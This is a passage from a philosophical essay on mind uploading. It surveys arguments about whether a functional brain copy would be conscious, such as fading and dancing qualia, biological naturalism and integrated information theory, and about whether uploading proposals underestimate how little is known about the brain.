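Suppose engineers solved all of these problems and ran a perfect functional copy of your brain on a computer. The copy would complain about its headaches exactly as you do, and according to functional sufficiency, it would also feel them.

A creature is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that creature. A bat is probably conscious in this sense, and a stone probably isn't. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts, "qualia". Cao doubts that anything except living tissue could be a perfect functional copy of a brain. But uploading also depends on functional sufficiency, the claim that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. If that claim is false, uploading fails even if other materials could make a perfect functional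 copy.

### Storms and calculators

Searle argued in 1980 that no program could be enough to produce a mind, partly because simulating something isn't the same as duplicating it. He saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to have experiences than to expect a model of a rainstorm to get anyone wet. He thought a machine could be conscious if it had the causal powers that brains use to produce consciousness, but that running a program wouldn't provide them.

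The usual reply is Chalmers's point that a simulated computer is a computer. Similarly, a commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add.

Seth accepts examples of both kinds and offers a rule for telling them apart. A simulation of something is sure to be an instance of it only if computation is enough for that thing. Computation is enough for adding but not for rain or digestion, because those involve water and food. The storm and the calculator therefore don't settle by themselves whether computation is enough for consciousness, since the dispute is about which of them consciousness resembles. Some people reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. As Seth says, this assumes that the simulated person feels something, which the argument was supposed to show.

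Seth doesn't apply the same doubt to intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. A computer that simulates playing chess well enough does play chess. On this view, an upload might keep your appointments, finish your novel and talk to your relatives without feeling anything. Most people who hope to survive as an upload also want to go on having feelings.

### Fading qualia

Some philosophers find it obvious that strange systems with the right organisation wouldn't be conscious. Block imagined the population of China organised so that each person played the part of a neuron, and thought it bizarre to suppose that the whole country would then have experiences. Chalmers replies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons should have experiences, and yet they do. He thinks intuitions can't settle this, so he considers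 what would happen to someone whose brain changed gradually from one kind of system to the other.

The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as you, in enough detail to share all your dispositions to behave, but isn't conscious.
2. There is then a series of systems between you and Robot. In each one, a chip replaces one more neuron and does exactly what that neuron did.
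3. Somewhere in the series, consciousness either disappears suddenly or fades away.
4. It is very implausible that it disappears suddenly. Replacing one neuron would switch off a whole world of experience, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for this to happen.
5. If it fades, there is a system in the middle, Joe, whose experiences are much duller than yours but who says and believes that they are just as vivid.
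6. It is very implausible that a conscious, rational and attentive being could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

In Chalmers's example, you are at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache. Joe is also there and raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only a pale pink and a murky brown. He complains about his headache but feels only a slight twinge.

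The argument doesn't depend on a neuron being simple. Chalmers says that if cells other than neurons matter, they are part of the organisation too, and chips would have to replace them. He claims only that fading qualia are unlikely to occur in the actual world, not that they are logically impossible, and he describes the argument as a case from plausibility, not a proof.

Searle described a different outcome, in which you find that you are going blind as the chips go in. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to tell them that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. In this version you are right about your experience but can't report it.

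Chalmers has a good answer. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, so nothing in them could correspond to your new horror. Searle presumably doesn't think the horror is in the chips either. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain, you could not have the new belief.

People sometimes make large mistakes about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients don't reason normally, while Joe reasons as well as you do. Ordinary experience can also fade, as when you fall asleep, but then your abilities fade too, whereas Joe can still tell apart every shade that you can.

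A brain made of chips connected like neurons still differs from an upload, because most computers would run a brain model by updating its parts in turn, with far fewer processors than there are neurons. To cover this case, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. The people gradually take over one another's work, recording each neuron's state on paper, until one person does everything. He thinks the system would still be conscious if its causal organisation survived, even if that organisation existed only among marks on paper.

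This step is weaker than the rest. Neurons affect one another directly, whereas the tiny person has to read one mark on the paper and write another. Chalmers calls this person a causal facilitator, and one could say that the marks affect one another through the person. A critic could equally say that only a description of the organisation remains. Someone could therefore accept the argument about chips and still doubt that software on an ordinary computer would be conscious.

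### Dancing qualia

Even if fading qualia are impossible, a silicon copy might have different experiences from yours. It might see blue where you see red, while calling it "red" and stopping at the same traffic lights. Chalmers has another argument against this:

1. Suppose that your silicon copy sees blue where you see red.
2. Replace your brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must change the experience by a noticeable amount.
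3. Take the tenth of the brain that changes in that step, build its silicon counterpart, and connect both to the rest of the brain through a switch.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth changes the experience back and forth, say from red to blue and back to red.
5. Both circuits do the same job, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at an apple and paying full attention.
6. It is extremely implausible that anyone could fail to notice this. So the silicon copy probably sees red.

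Chalmers adds that the molecules in your brain change all the time. If experience depended on details that don't affect the brain's organisation, your experiences might be shifting back and forth now without your noticing.

Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. It doesn't rule out changes at the edge of attention, or differences too small to notice, such as between two neighbouring shades of red. It also doesn't apply directly to a copy that runs at a different speed, because a fast circuit can't simply replace a slow one. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed changed qualia when nothing else did. That seems reasonable, but uploads would quite likely run at a different speed from brains, so this gap matters more for uploading than for philosophy in general.

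The switch must also replace only a fairly small part of the brain. If it replaced half, one could say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

Chalmers once thought this argument was the stronger of the two, but he now prefers the one about fading. Both rely on the premise that conscious beings who are rational and paying attention don't make huge mistakes about their experience. Our evidence for this premise comes from creatures with brains made entirely of neurons, so we are extrapolating when we assume it holds for Joe, whose brain is half silicon.

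### How to resist the argument

Block thinks Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, changing the material would change Joe's experience, and his ability to examine that experience would be malfunctioning. Chalmers says Joe has no malfunction because he has the same organisation as you. But someone who thinks the material matters needn't agree that a malfunction must be a fault in organisation. Seth adds that a person's experience could change without the person experiencing the change. Psychologists have shown that people can miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at.

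These replies accept that Joe could be badly wrong about his experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid accepting this. Suppose people replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a faint statue or a statue of somebody else.

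Mogensen suggests that consciousness could work in the same way. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain, as water is a particular liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. In the middle of the series, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe has your vivid experience, and he would definitely have no other experience. Joe would then be a borderline case of a conscious being, rather than a conscious being who mistakes pink for red, and we have no evidence about how well borderline cases know themselves.

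Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen replies that conscious animals evolved very gradually from creatures that weren't conscious, so a sharp boundary would be very hard to believe. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question, since nobody who identifies consciousness with brain activity has a reason to expect one.

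Other philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, replacing one particular neuron would end Joe's experience all at once, which Chalmers considers absurd. Mogensen compares this to repeatedly writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, whatever carries Joe's experience might decay gradually while the experience itself stays vivid until it ends.

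Sebastián and Martínez offer a mathematical version of a sudden ending, which Mogensen discusses. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. With suitable units, H can settle at a value above 0.7 as long as L is more than −1/4. If L falls even slightly below that, zero is the only value at which H can settle, and the experience dies out. So a tiny change in the brain could end a vivid experience.

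Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows an equation like this. H also has to pass through every value between 0.7 and zero, so experience would fade for a time, perhaps a short one. The pencil analogy is better because it relies only on the difference between what carries a message and what the message is about.

Mogensen's replies need one more assumption. Suppose surgeons first replaced all the neurons that handle vision, and no others. One might expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing, which would make him badly wrong about himself again. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a whole. Joe's hearing would then be in the same uncertain state as his sight.

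This assumption is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a very similar one, so he isn't in a good position to object. Some people reject it because they think activity in a small area at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself. But people might be unable to report such activity, which would cast doubt on the premise that they are generally right about their own experience.

Mogensen shows that someone can hold a biological theory of consciousness without accepting anything as strange as Joe, but he doesn't show that such a theory is true. The statue example shows what would happen if consciousness were like being bronze, but consciousness would survive the change to gold if it were like having the shape of Aristotle.

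### What neural implants show

Neural implants are the closest real-life equivalent to these experiments, though the resemblance is loose. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who had electrodes implanted in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. Stimulation through the electrodes made the patient see simple visual forms, and researchers have produced more detailed ones in monkeys.

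The result shows that an experience can begin with a signal from a machine, which isn't very surprising, since light and sound also come from outside the brain. The electrodes stimulated the patient's visual cortex rather than replacing it, and living neurons did the remaining processing. Retinal implants similarly stimulate surviving cells in the eye, and cochlear implants stimulate the nerve that carries sound signals to the brain. Experimental memory prostheses stimulate the hippocampus with electrical patterns, but the hippocampus still has to form the memory.

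The visual forms that one patient saw are weak evidence that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. A biological naturalist can say that the patient was conscious of them because living tissue was producing the experience. Chalmers's switch would replace a tenth of the brain, or more than eight billion neurons, and no implant replaces the function of anywhere near that many.

Replacing part of the cortex, rather than just its input, would be a better test. Experience would have to depend on that part, since people can lose some brain tissue without losing consciousness. Even then, researchers could judge the patient's experience only from what the patient said and did. Chalmers predicts that anyone who tried such a replacement would report no change and become more convinced that organisation is what matters. But they would report this whether or not their experience had changed,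 because a chip with the right function would produce the same words.

### The case for biology

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. Searle introduced the term, and Seth uses it for the claim that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He doesn't think living things have to be made of carbon.

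Seth's positive case begins with the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, so that what you see is its best guess about what caused the signals from your eyes. Seth thinks the brain also predicts the state of the inside of the body, such as its blood pressure, mainly to keep the body within safe limits. Emotions would then track how well things are going for your body, which could explain why they feel good or bad, while vision presents you with objects in space.

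Every cell, including every neuron, has to keep itself alive. Seth cites recent work which suggests that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals. If so, the same spike can be both a signal to other neurons and part of the cell's own upkeep. Cells also continually rebuild their own materials and boundaries, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than itself. Seth argues that we can't separate what a living thing does from what it is.

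Seth connects these ideas through Friston's free-energy principle. Living things have to stay within the narrow range of states in which they can survive, and according to the principle they do this by minimising a quantity that can, under some assumptions, be treated as prediction error. If that is right, a cell keeping itself alive and a brain perceiving are carrying out the same kind of process. Seth suggests that the free energy in metabolism and the free energy in perception may in some sense be physically the same, though he notes that researchers dispute this.

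An upload could have a simulated body with simulated blood pressure, and its simulated neurons could die if they failed to maintain themselves. But the computer wouldn't be keeping itself alive by running the program. If Seth is right, that could prevent the upload from being conscious, however accurate it was.

This makes a connection between life and feeling quite plausible for animals like us. The claim that nothing else could feel needs much more support. Emotions may have evolved to regulate bodies, just as hands evolved partly from fins, but a robot hand can still grip. Seth himself says the case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

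Godfrey-Smith (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* argues that animals don't act mainly to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live in its den for years, catching whatever walks past, but to mate it has to go out into a dangerous and unpredictable world. A spider that minimised surprise would stay at home and leave no descendants. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never sense whether any of them met a partner. Good timing therefore can't improve a coral's predictions, but natural selection still strongly favours it.

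The spider is a good objection to the idea that all behaviour serves prediction. It is a weaker objection to the claim that consciousness has something to do with regulating a living body, because that claim doesn't require all behaviour to serve prediction.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, proposes another candidate, the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These rhythms affect when neurons spike, and spikes affect them, but they aren't just the sum of the spikes. He offers several pieces of evidence:

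- The rhythms differ between sleep, wakefulness and anaesthesia, and between relaxed and attentive states.
- Flies, bees and octopuses have similar rhythms, which also vary with sleep and attention. When researchers used a reward circuit in a fly's brain to switch its attention to a less interesting object, a rhythm in its brain changed as well.
- People can do better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp makes one kind of slow rhythm more synchronised.

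The memory result is the most useful of these because the researchers changed the rhythm rather than only observing it. But remembering better isn't the same as being more conscious. Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products, like the hum of an old computer. Jellyfish-like animals also have simple rhythms, and they probably aren't conscious. Godfrey-Smith stresses that this part of neuroscience is very uncertain, and thinks only that the rhythms are part of the explanation.

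He points out that a computer can calculate how the rhythms would behave without having them. To have them, it would need new hardware, with something like cell membranes and a physical layout that affected the rhythms. So his objection applies to software and not to every artificial brain.

Godfrey-Smith also denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in whether they are conscious. But he thinks brains and computers do different things, no matter how the computer is programmed. So he needn't reject functional sufficiency if the organisation includes the rhythms. He would say that a digital computer only represents that organisation and doesn't have it.

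Block has long held that consciousness involves more than its functional role, a view he discussed on the Mindscape podcast in January 2026. He distinguishes a role from what realises it. A window and a dry biscuit share the role of being fragile, since both break when hit, but the physical structures that make them break are quite different.

Functionalists think that consciousness is like fragility, which a window and a biscuit share even though their underlying structures differ. Block thinks that consciousness could be more like the underlying structure. In humans the functional organisation and the physical structure beneath it always occur together, so studying humans can't easily show which of them consciousness is. Block's possibility is a serious one, but being possible isn't evidence that it is true.

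### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, an experience is the pattern of causes and effects within a physical system, and consciousness depends on neither life nor computation. The system must form a whole whose parts constrain one another in a way they couldn't separately. As Seth explains, a network in which signals only travel forward would have no consciousness on this theory, while one with the right physical loops would have some, whatever it was made of.

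Two systems can therefore do the same job and differ in consciousness. Suppose that a unit starts at zero and adds each new input to half of its previous value, using a loop. After three inputs its value is

I₃ + I₂/2 + I₁/4

A circuit without a loop could store the three inputs and work out the same total in one pass. The two circuits would give the same answers, but according to integrated information theory only the one with the loop could be conscious, and only if the loop were of the right kind.

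On this theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of the computer physically affect one another, not on what the program represents. An ordinary computer would have much the same physical structure whether it was running your upload or a spreadsheet. But a brain made of chips with the same physical connections as neurons might well be conscious. So a defender of the theory could accept Chalmers's conclusion about a chip-by-chip replacement but reject it when the tiny person with the written records takes over.

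The theory is intensely controversial. Other theories locate consciousness at other levels of description. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes five: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organisation of a living organism, and the organism's relation to its environment. Its model combines evidence at each level. Depending on the assumptions, it put the chance that today's language models are conscious anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent. These numbers illustrate how much the assumptions matter and aren't estimates of the real probability.

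A perfect upload would match a person at the first two levels but, on an ordinary computer, probably not at the third. A simulated body and world would count at the last two levels if they are like a simulated calculator, which really calculates, but not if they are like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet.

### Is there anything special about life?

Several properties that Seth emphasises may not be unique to living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner notes that engineers already use predictive processing and the free-energy principle to design AI systems. Some new chips work in continuous time, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. If consciousness depended on any of these, some machines could soon have it.

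Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. Either they name a definite property and engineers soon build it into a machine, or they keep moving to whichever properties of life machines still lack. To avoid this, he suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no mathematical description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. People build an upload from a mathematical description, so on this definition, fitting that description wouldn't be enough to make it conscious.

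This definition is clear, but it makes the view very hard to support, because we would have to know that no description works, including those nobody has thought of. The definition may also exclude Seth, who says he wouldn't mind if finer-grained functional descriptions turned out to explain the special properties of living matter. The dilemma is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rule out machines altogether than for Seth, who already accepts that a machine could be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on his article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

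Schwitzgebel sorts biological naturalists by what they think computers will lack. In the first version of the view, computers will never match even the broad abilities of conscious animals, because those abilities require something like metabolism. In the second, a computer could behave like a person, a dog or a frog and have similar broad mental capacities, but it wouldn't be conscious because it would lack some low-level process.

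Schwitzgebel thinks the first flavor makes a risky prediction. Its defenders have to show that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could never realistically have it. Most of the abilities that scientific theories of consciousness emphasise, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own states, seem like ones computers could have. Computers aren't yet as good as frogs at moving around a complicated world, but he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't be. Anyone who accepts that a computer could perfectly copy a brain's functions has already given up this flavor.

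The second version has a different problem. If two beings both learn, talk about themselves, cooperate and make long-term plans, but only one of them is conscious, then consciousness makes no difference to any of those things. Schwitzgebel finds this possible but unnatural, and thinks anyone who believes it should give an argument for it.

His argument about aliens, made with the philosopher Jeremy Pober, also counts against the second flavour. It relies on Copernican mediocrity, the idea that we shouldn't assume we are special.

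This is a good argument against the view that consciousness needs our particular chemistry, but a weaker one for conscious uploads, because the aliens evolved and are presumably living things that eat, repair themselves and can die. Seth can agree that all of them are conscious and still deny that a computer program is. Schwitzgebel would ask why that difference matters when so many others don't, and Seth's account of emotion and bodily regulation at least begins to answer this.

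### Could anyone find out?

Klatzmann and Doerig ask what evidence could support biological naturalism, and they argue that the answer depends on what biology is supposed to contribute.

On one view, called Type A, biology matters to consciousness even though it doesn't let the brain process information in any special way. For example, an electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can both carry out the logical operation AND. A defender of Type A could say that the two process the same information but differ physically in ways that matter to consciousness. On another view, called Type B, biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that machines can't carry out.

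Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could ever test Type A, because every test of consciousness relies in the end on what people say or do. If surgeons replaced a part of the brain crucial for consciousness with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient would pass every test and insist that nothing had changed. A defender of Type A could say that consciousness had gone, but couldn't point to any observation that supported this. The same doubt would apply to the blind patient's reports of visual forms if the implant lacked the relevant biology.

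Type B can be tested. Its defenders would need to find a feature that only living things can have, and show that consciousness changes when that feature changes. For example, experimental evidence links consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way. Type B is also compatible with functionalism, because it constrains the substrate indirectly, as Cao's constraint does. Milinkovic and Aru's view could perhaps be read this way.

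Only Type A, a direct constraint, contradicts functional sufficiency. Type B gives a reason to doubt that a perfect functional copy could exist, but no reason to doubt that such a copy would be conscious.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that both biological naturalism and computational functionalism could be false. Consciousness might depend on something that abstract computation leaves out but that isn't unique to living things, as in integrated information theory. That theory is similarly hard to test, because a circuit with a loop and one without can give the same answers.

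An untestable claim can still be true, as Klatzmann and Doerig also accept. Scientists have good reason to work on testable claims, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to let technicians slice up their brain. The upload will recognise its family and say that it feels fine whether Type A or functional sufficiency is true, so asking it won't show whether the person survived.

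## Whether uploading proposals rest on ignorance of the brain

Some critics say uploading sounds feasible only because people overestimate how much neuroscientists know about the brain. Three essays made this case in 2015 and 2016, and people who want to preserve brains for future uploading answered each one. The answers came from Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who develops electron microscopes for mapping brains, and from the Brain Preservation Foundation, where he was president.

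### Kassan and "near-total ignorance"

Peter Kassan's *Uploading Your Mind Does Not Compute*, published in the magazine Skeptic in 2016, dismisses uploading as "science fantasy" and refers to "our near-total ignorance" of the brain. Kassan points out that uploading a mind means recording a brain and then simulating it, because a mind isn't a computer file. He thinks an accurate model would require an exact count of a person's neurons and detailed information about each. Neurons vary a great deal. Some have no output fibre, some have no dendrites, and some signal electrically as well as chemically. Kassan also thinks nobody could slice a brain without destroying countless synapses.

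*Skeptic* printed a reply in the same issue, Hayworth's (2015) *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, which compares uploading to building self-sustaining cities on Mars. Hayworth argues that reasonable people can disagree about whether that will take fifty years or a thousand, but that the difficulty doesn't make it impossible.

Hayworth had the better argument about slicing. Microscopists had been reconstructing synapses from sliced brain tissue since 1958. Newer machines photograph the surface of a block of tissue, scrape off a layer 25 nanometres thick with a diamond knife, and photograph the new surface, so there are no slices to collect. Hayworth estimated that 3,000 of the fastest microscopes could image a human brain in ten years. Researchers have since mapped a fruit fly's whole brain. The human samples are still tiny, mainly because of a shortage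 of equipment and money, not ignorance of how brains work.

Hayworth cites experiments on mice to answer the charge that uploading proposals rest on ignorance of the brain. Researchers genetically marked the neurons that were active while a mouse formed a fear memory. When they switched those neurons on with light, the mouse recalled the memory. Researchers later used the same method to give mice a false memory. In another experiment, researchers marked synapses that had grown while mice learned a task, then shrank only those synapses with a flash of light, and the mice got worse at the task.

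This is good evidence that synapses are involved in memory, but it doesn't show that they hold everything a memory needs. Cutting a wire can silence a radio even though the music isn't stored in the wire. Researchers can also bring back a memory by switching on marked neurons without learning what the memory is about, but an upload would need its content. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviewed this research a few years later and found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof was still missing.

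Hayworth also cites ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that researchers have applied to problem solving, attention and language. ACT-R keeps current information in a few temporary stores and has a large set of if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to add 7 and 5, look up the sum in memory". Every 50 milliseconds, the program compares all the rules with the contents of the stores, and a matching rule then changes those contents. Models built this way predict people's reaction times, learning rates and patterns of activity in brain scans. Hayworth calls ACT-R a summary of what we think we know, and concedes that it isn't complete or universally accepted.

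ACT-R shows that "near-total ignorance" is an exaggeration, but it is a general theory of how thinking works, which uploaders say they don't need. They need to know whether a scan that recorded synapses but missed ion channels would leave out something important, and ACT-R includes neither. Hayworth adds that models of the brain regions behind ACT-R place learning mainly in one type of synapse. That is closer to what uploaders need, but a model that assumes synapses hold memories can't be much evidence that they do.

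A third article in the same issue, *Virtual Immortality*, mentions the ten billion proteins in each neuron and asks how much of the brain's complexity a full copy would require. It answers, "Who knows?"

### Miller and the very far future

Kenneth Miller, who studies mathematical models of brain circuits at Columbia University, wrote in the New York Times in 2015 that he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't someday reconstruct a working brain from detailed knowledge of its structure. But he thought it might take thousands or even millions of years.

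Miller suggests that emulating a brain might require a scan that captures the molecular state of every synapse and dendrite. A connectome might give the average strength of each connection, but the actual strength varies over time. Dendrites and synapses constantly adapt, partly to learn and partly to keep the brain stable and prevent seizures. Chemicals from the brainstem affect whether we are awake or attentive, and hormones from the body affect what we want.

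The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* answers that computing power and research funding are growing quickly, and that future models can include any of these features that turn out to matter. The foundation also argues that the brain is noisy and has a lot of redundancy, so it probably doesn't rely on individual molecules.

Noise is a good reason to think that the exact position of one receptor can't matter much, since molecules are constantly moving. But the number of receptors at a synapse could still matter, because it can stay roughly the same while individual receptors come and go. Features can't always be added later, either. If the scan destroyed the brain without recording how many receptors each synapse had, nobody can go back and count them.

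The foundation expected researchers to have validated models of long-term memory storage, at least for simple animals, within a decade. That decade is over, and neuroscientists still disagree about which features of a brain hold its memories. So far Miller looks closer to the truth, although he seems to have had no better basis for "millions of years" than the foundation had for its ten-year prediction.

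### Hendricks and the two connectomes

Michael Hendricks studies the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers had known its connectome for about thirty years when he wrote his essay for MIT Technology Review, parts of which are reprinted in *Cryonics and connectomics* (2015). Hendricks argues that if we could upload any brain, it should be this one, but that the wiring alone lacks most of the information needed to simulate the worm. From a synapse, we can learn that one neuron may affect another, but "little or nothing" about how.

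*Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* calls this misleading. Hayworth says the worm is hard to simulate because researchers don't know enough about how its types of neuron and synapse behave, and that advocates of uploading expect decades of separate experiments to supply that knowledge. He asks whether someone who had it could tell from the structure of one worm's nervous system whether that worm had learned to avoid a smell. He also points out that in the mammalian retina, where biologists know the cell types well, the wiring reveals a great deal about what each cell responds to.

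In the comments, Hendricks agrees that simulating a worm is possible in principle, and says Hayworth has mostly repeated Hendricks's own point that the connectome isn't enough. But he doubts that learning always changes a worm's wiring. For example, when worms learn to avoid a taste, one version of an insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. As far as he remembers, the researchers who discovered this found no change in the shape of the cells or synapses, though nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

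Robert McIntyre, who develops methods of preserving brains, suggests that Hendricks and Hayworth are using the word "connectome" differently. Hendricks means a diagram with a dot for each neuron and a line for each connection. Hayworth means everything an expert could infer from electron microscope images, such as a neuron's type from its shape and its neurotransmitter from its type.

McIntyre is probably right, and later research supports both Hendricks and Hayworth, each on his own definition. Randi and colleagues found that predictions from the worm's wiring were worse than guessing the average, as Hendricks would expect. Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength, as Hayworth would hope. Whether such images show everything that learning changes in a brain is still an open factual question, which a change of definition can't settle.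 They may not if some of those changes are only receptors moving from one place to another.

### The philosophers' versions

Eric Mandelbaum develops the criticism in *Everything and More*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulation looks more promising than other routes to an artificial mind because its builders could copy a brain without fully understanding it.
2. This is most plausible if a connectome, in the sense of a wiring diagram, is enough to reproduce a person's psychology.
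3. But chemicals that aren't in the wiring diagram change how neurons work and how people think and feel.
4. So the mind depends either on functional details smaller than neurons or on biology itself.
5. If it depends on smaller functional details, builders need far more knowledge and data, and emulation loses its advantage.
6. If consciousness depends on biology itself, a computer copy wouldn't be conscious.

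Mandelbaum has good evidence for step 3. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in *C. elegans*, and drugs can quickly make people sleepy, excited or prone to hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out that consciousness depends on biology.

Step 5 is less convincing because it confuses needing more data with needing more understanding. The principle that Mandelbaum criticises, which Sandberg calls "nonorganicism", requires builders to understand the brain's component parts and how they interact. Receptors are component parts, just as neurons are. Including them in a model would require many more measurements, but not a theory of how the brain produces intelligence. Mandelbaum is right that copying every molecule would be hopeless, but there are many levels of detail between that and a wiring diagram. Most participants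 in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop already expected to need more than wiring.

Drugs are also a weaker objection to uploading than they seem. Someone who has hallucinated for an evening is usually much the same person a few days later, so the lasting structure of the brain must be enough to restore their normal state of mind. As with adenosine, an emulation would need to include how such chemicals act, but probably not how much of each was present on the day of the scan.

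Mandelbaum also worries that uploads without feelings would have no desires. Many philosophers think that beliefs must interact with desires to count as beliefs, so these uploads might not have beliefs either. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. This is a serious problem for a copy that contains only the wiring, since chemicals such as dopamine help motivate people. It is a much smaller problem for an emulation that includes those chemicals, because such a copy would get up and go to work for the same internal reasons as the original, whether or not it felt anything.

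Piccinini also rejects uploading, which is interesting because he thinks the brain computes and that computation is medium-independent. In his view, uploading requires three assumptions:

1. People can build realistic computer simulations of human brains.
2. Those simulations would have conscious minds like those of the brains they simulate.
3. The original minds would survive in the simulations.

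Piccinini argues that mind uploading requires three assumptions: that we can build realistic computational simulations of human brains, that these simulations would have conscious minds like those of the brains they simulate, and that a person's mind would survive through the simulation. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. The first covers scale separation and computability in practice, and the second is a version of functional sufficiency. Ignorance of the brain bears mostly on the first. The third is about personal identity, so people might still disagree about it even if neuroscience were complete.

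### Copying a chip

The uploaders' central claim is that people can copy something without understanding it, and this is clearly true of some things. Someone who doesn't read Finnish can photocopy a page of it. Hayworth's example is an artificial neural network. He could copy its connection strengths to another computer and have a working network there, without knowing what any particular connection contributes.

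An artificial neural network can be copied to another machine because engineers designed it and know exactly which of its properties matter. They need the connection strengths, the wiring and the rule each unit follows, and can ignore the colour of the machine's case and the temperature of its memory. Nobody designed the brain, so neuroscientists have to discover which of its properties matter.

Suppose engineers find an unfamiliar chip with a million parts and want to copy it. They have no idea what it is for, but they know that each part takes two inputs, a and b, and that the signal is the electric charge. High charge counts as 1 and low charge as 0, and every part follows the rule

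output = 1 − a × b

Each part's output is low only when both its inputs are high. The engineers record the wiring and the charges, write a program that applies this rule to every part, and get a copy that does whatever the original did. They can do this without ever finding out whether the original played chess, calculated wages or did something else.

Now suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the signal is the charge or the temperature. At one part, both inputs have high charge, but one is warm and the other is cool. If the signal is the charge, the output is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the signal is the temperature, with warm as 1 and cool as 0, the output is 1 − 1 × 0 = 1. A wrong guess therefore produces the wrong output at this part, which then feeds into other parts. The copy's behavior will soon bear no relation to the original's, however precisely the engineer measured the temperatures.

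So copying something requires knowing which properties of its parts carry the signal, but not how the whole works. The engineers can find out which properties matter without learning what the chip is for. They can warm one input while keeping its charge the same, and see whether the output changes. Neuroscientists do something similar when they shrink a synapse or block a receptor and see what happens.

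One reason the brain is harder to copy than the chip is that some properties may matter only in certain conditions. Suppose heat makes the chip's parts respond a little late, but this has no effect until many of them are working at full speed. A test of one part on a bench would suggest that temperature doesn't matter, and a copy that ignored temperature would fail on the hardest problems.

Some of a chip's properties disappear when the power is off. If the chip holds its data as electric charge that leaks away within seconds, a scan of the disconnected chip will record the wiring but none of the data. People who plan to upload minds by scanning dead brains are assuming that memories persist after death, as the wiring does when the power is off.

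The engineers can also check their copy by comparing its outputs with the original's, because a chip has a fixed set of output pins. With a copy of a person, someone has to decide which outputs count. The Brain Preservation Foundation asks, for example, whether people would accept a copy with all their own memories but a standard set of perineuronal nets, the mesh of molecules around some neurons that may regulate how easily they learn. Whether the nets matter depends partly on the answer, which neuroscience can't provide.

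*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists candidates for what carries a memory: changes in the strength of synapses, new synapses, chemical changes inside cells, changes in the ion channels that make a neuron easier or harder to fire, changes in the insulation around nerve fibres, and changes in perineuronal nets. If each of these six might or might not hold something a copy needs, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible answers to the question of what to scan. The brain might also keep the same information in more than one way, in which case a scan could miss one kind of change without losing anything.

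One result suggests that synapses may not be the only things that store memories. In mature tissue from the hippocampus, the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappear when the tissue gets cold, then come back in the same places when it warms up. Something else in the tissue presumably records where they were. People can keep their memories through cooling that stops their brain activity, so whatever holds those memories must survive the cold.

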